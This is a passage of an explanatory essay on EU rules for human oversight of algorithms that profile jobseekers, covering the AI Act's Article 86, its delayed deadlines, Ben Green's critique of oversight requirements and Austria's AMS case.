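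The provider, which develops a high-risk system, must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret or disregard its output, and remain aware of automation bias. The deployer, here the employment service, must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell jobseekers that it is using the system to make or assist decisions about them. Public bodies must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. To check predictions about who will still be unemployed after a year, a service would need to keep some records for longer than six months.

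Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation even when a human takes the decision:

| | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | The decision is solely automated, or the score largely determines it | The service bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, and the person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Required effect | Legal or similarly significant | Legal or similarly significant |
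| What the person can learn | How the system used her data to reach the result | What role the system played, and the main elements of the decision |

Marta could use Article 86 without proving that her caseworker deferred to the score. She might learn less about the score this way, but the main elements of the decision should include any reasons the caseworker had of their own.

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, gives the new date for systems listed in Annex III as 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a separate chapter from the oversight duties, but it depends on the same classification, so jobseekers probably cannot use it before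 then.

Older systems may have even more time to comply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amendments also clarify a grace period for systems already on the market. The Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to make such systems comply.

The GDPR remains the relevant law in 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed changes that would reword Article 22 but keep the word "solely". The Datenschutzbehörde, Austria's data protection authority, expected the negotiations to last at least two to three years (*Newsletter Nr. 03/25*, 2025).

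### Whether human oversight is worth requiring

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks that laws of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared what 41 policies expected of human overseers with research on how people use algorithms. He concludes that people mostly cannot do what these policies require. He also concludes that the policies legitimise flawed systems. An authority can introduce a tool that it would struggle to defend without human oversight by saying that an official will catch the mistakes. When the official misses one, the authority and the tool's supplier can blame her.

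The 2025 Austrian ruling illustrates Green's concern, because the court accepted the system on the basis of safeguards that nobody had shown to work in routine use. Under Green's proposal, before adopting an algorithm, an authority would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public could review and reject the plan. The AMS could have gathered some evidence about oversight in its pilot by hiding the score in a random share of cases.

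Some field evidence fits his account badly, because Swiss caseworkers ignored recommendations instead of deferring to them. But his argument doesn't depend on deference, because caseworkers who override a tool and make worse decisions, as they seem to have done in Sweden, also fail to correct its flaws.

The best reason to keep human oversight is that a caseworker can act on facts the system doesn't have before the decision does harm. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County appear to have done this when the scores on their screens were too low. In Australia, nobody could do this when software cancelled people's payments. A caseworker who rarely improves the average decision may still be the only person who can help someone with unusual circumstances.

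Green objects to treating a human's presence as sufficient reason to approve a system, and someone who values oversight can agree with that. He would not leave these decisions to computers. It is harder to agree on what a service should do while it has no good evidence either way. Green's approach would keep the algorithm out of use, which protects people from an untested system but leaves them with caseworkers' unaided judgement, which did poorly in the Swedish service's own test.

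A limited trial would be a reasonable compromise if the service records what caseworkers decide with and without the score and lets jobseekers challenge the results. Austria's employment service, the AMS, did not get that far. It won its case, but it had to delete its data and never used the system nationally, so nobody knows whether its caseworkers would have deferred to the score.
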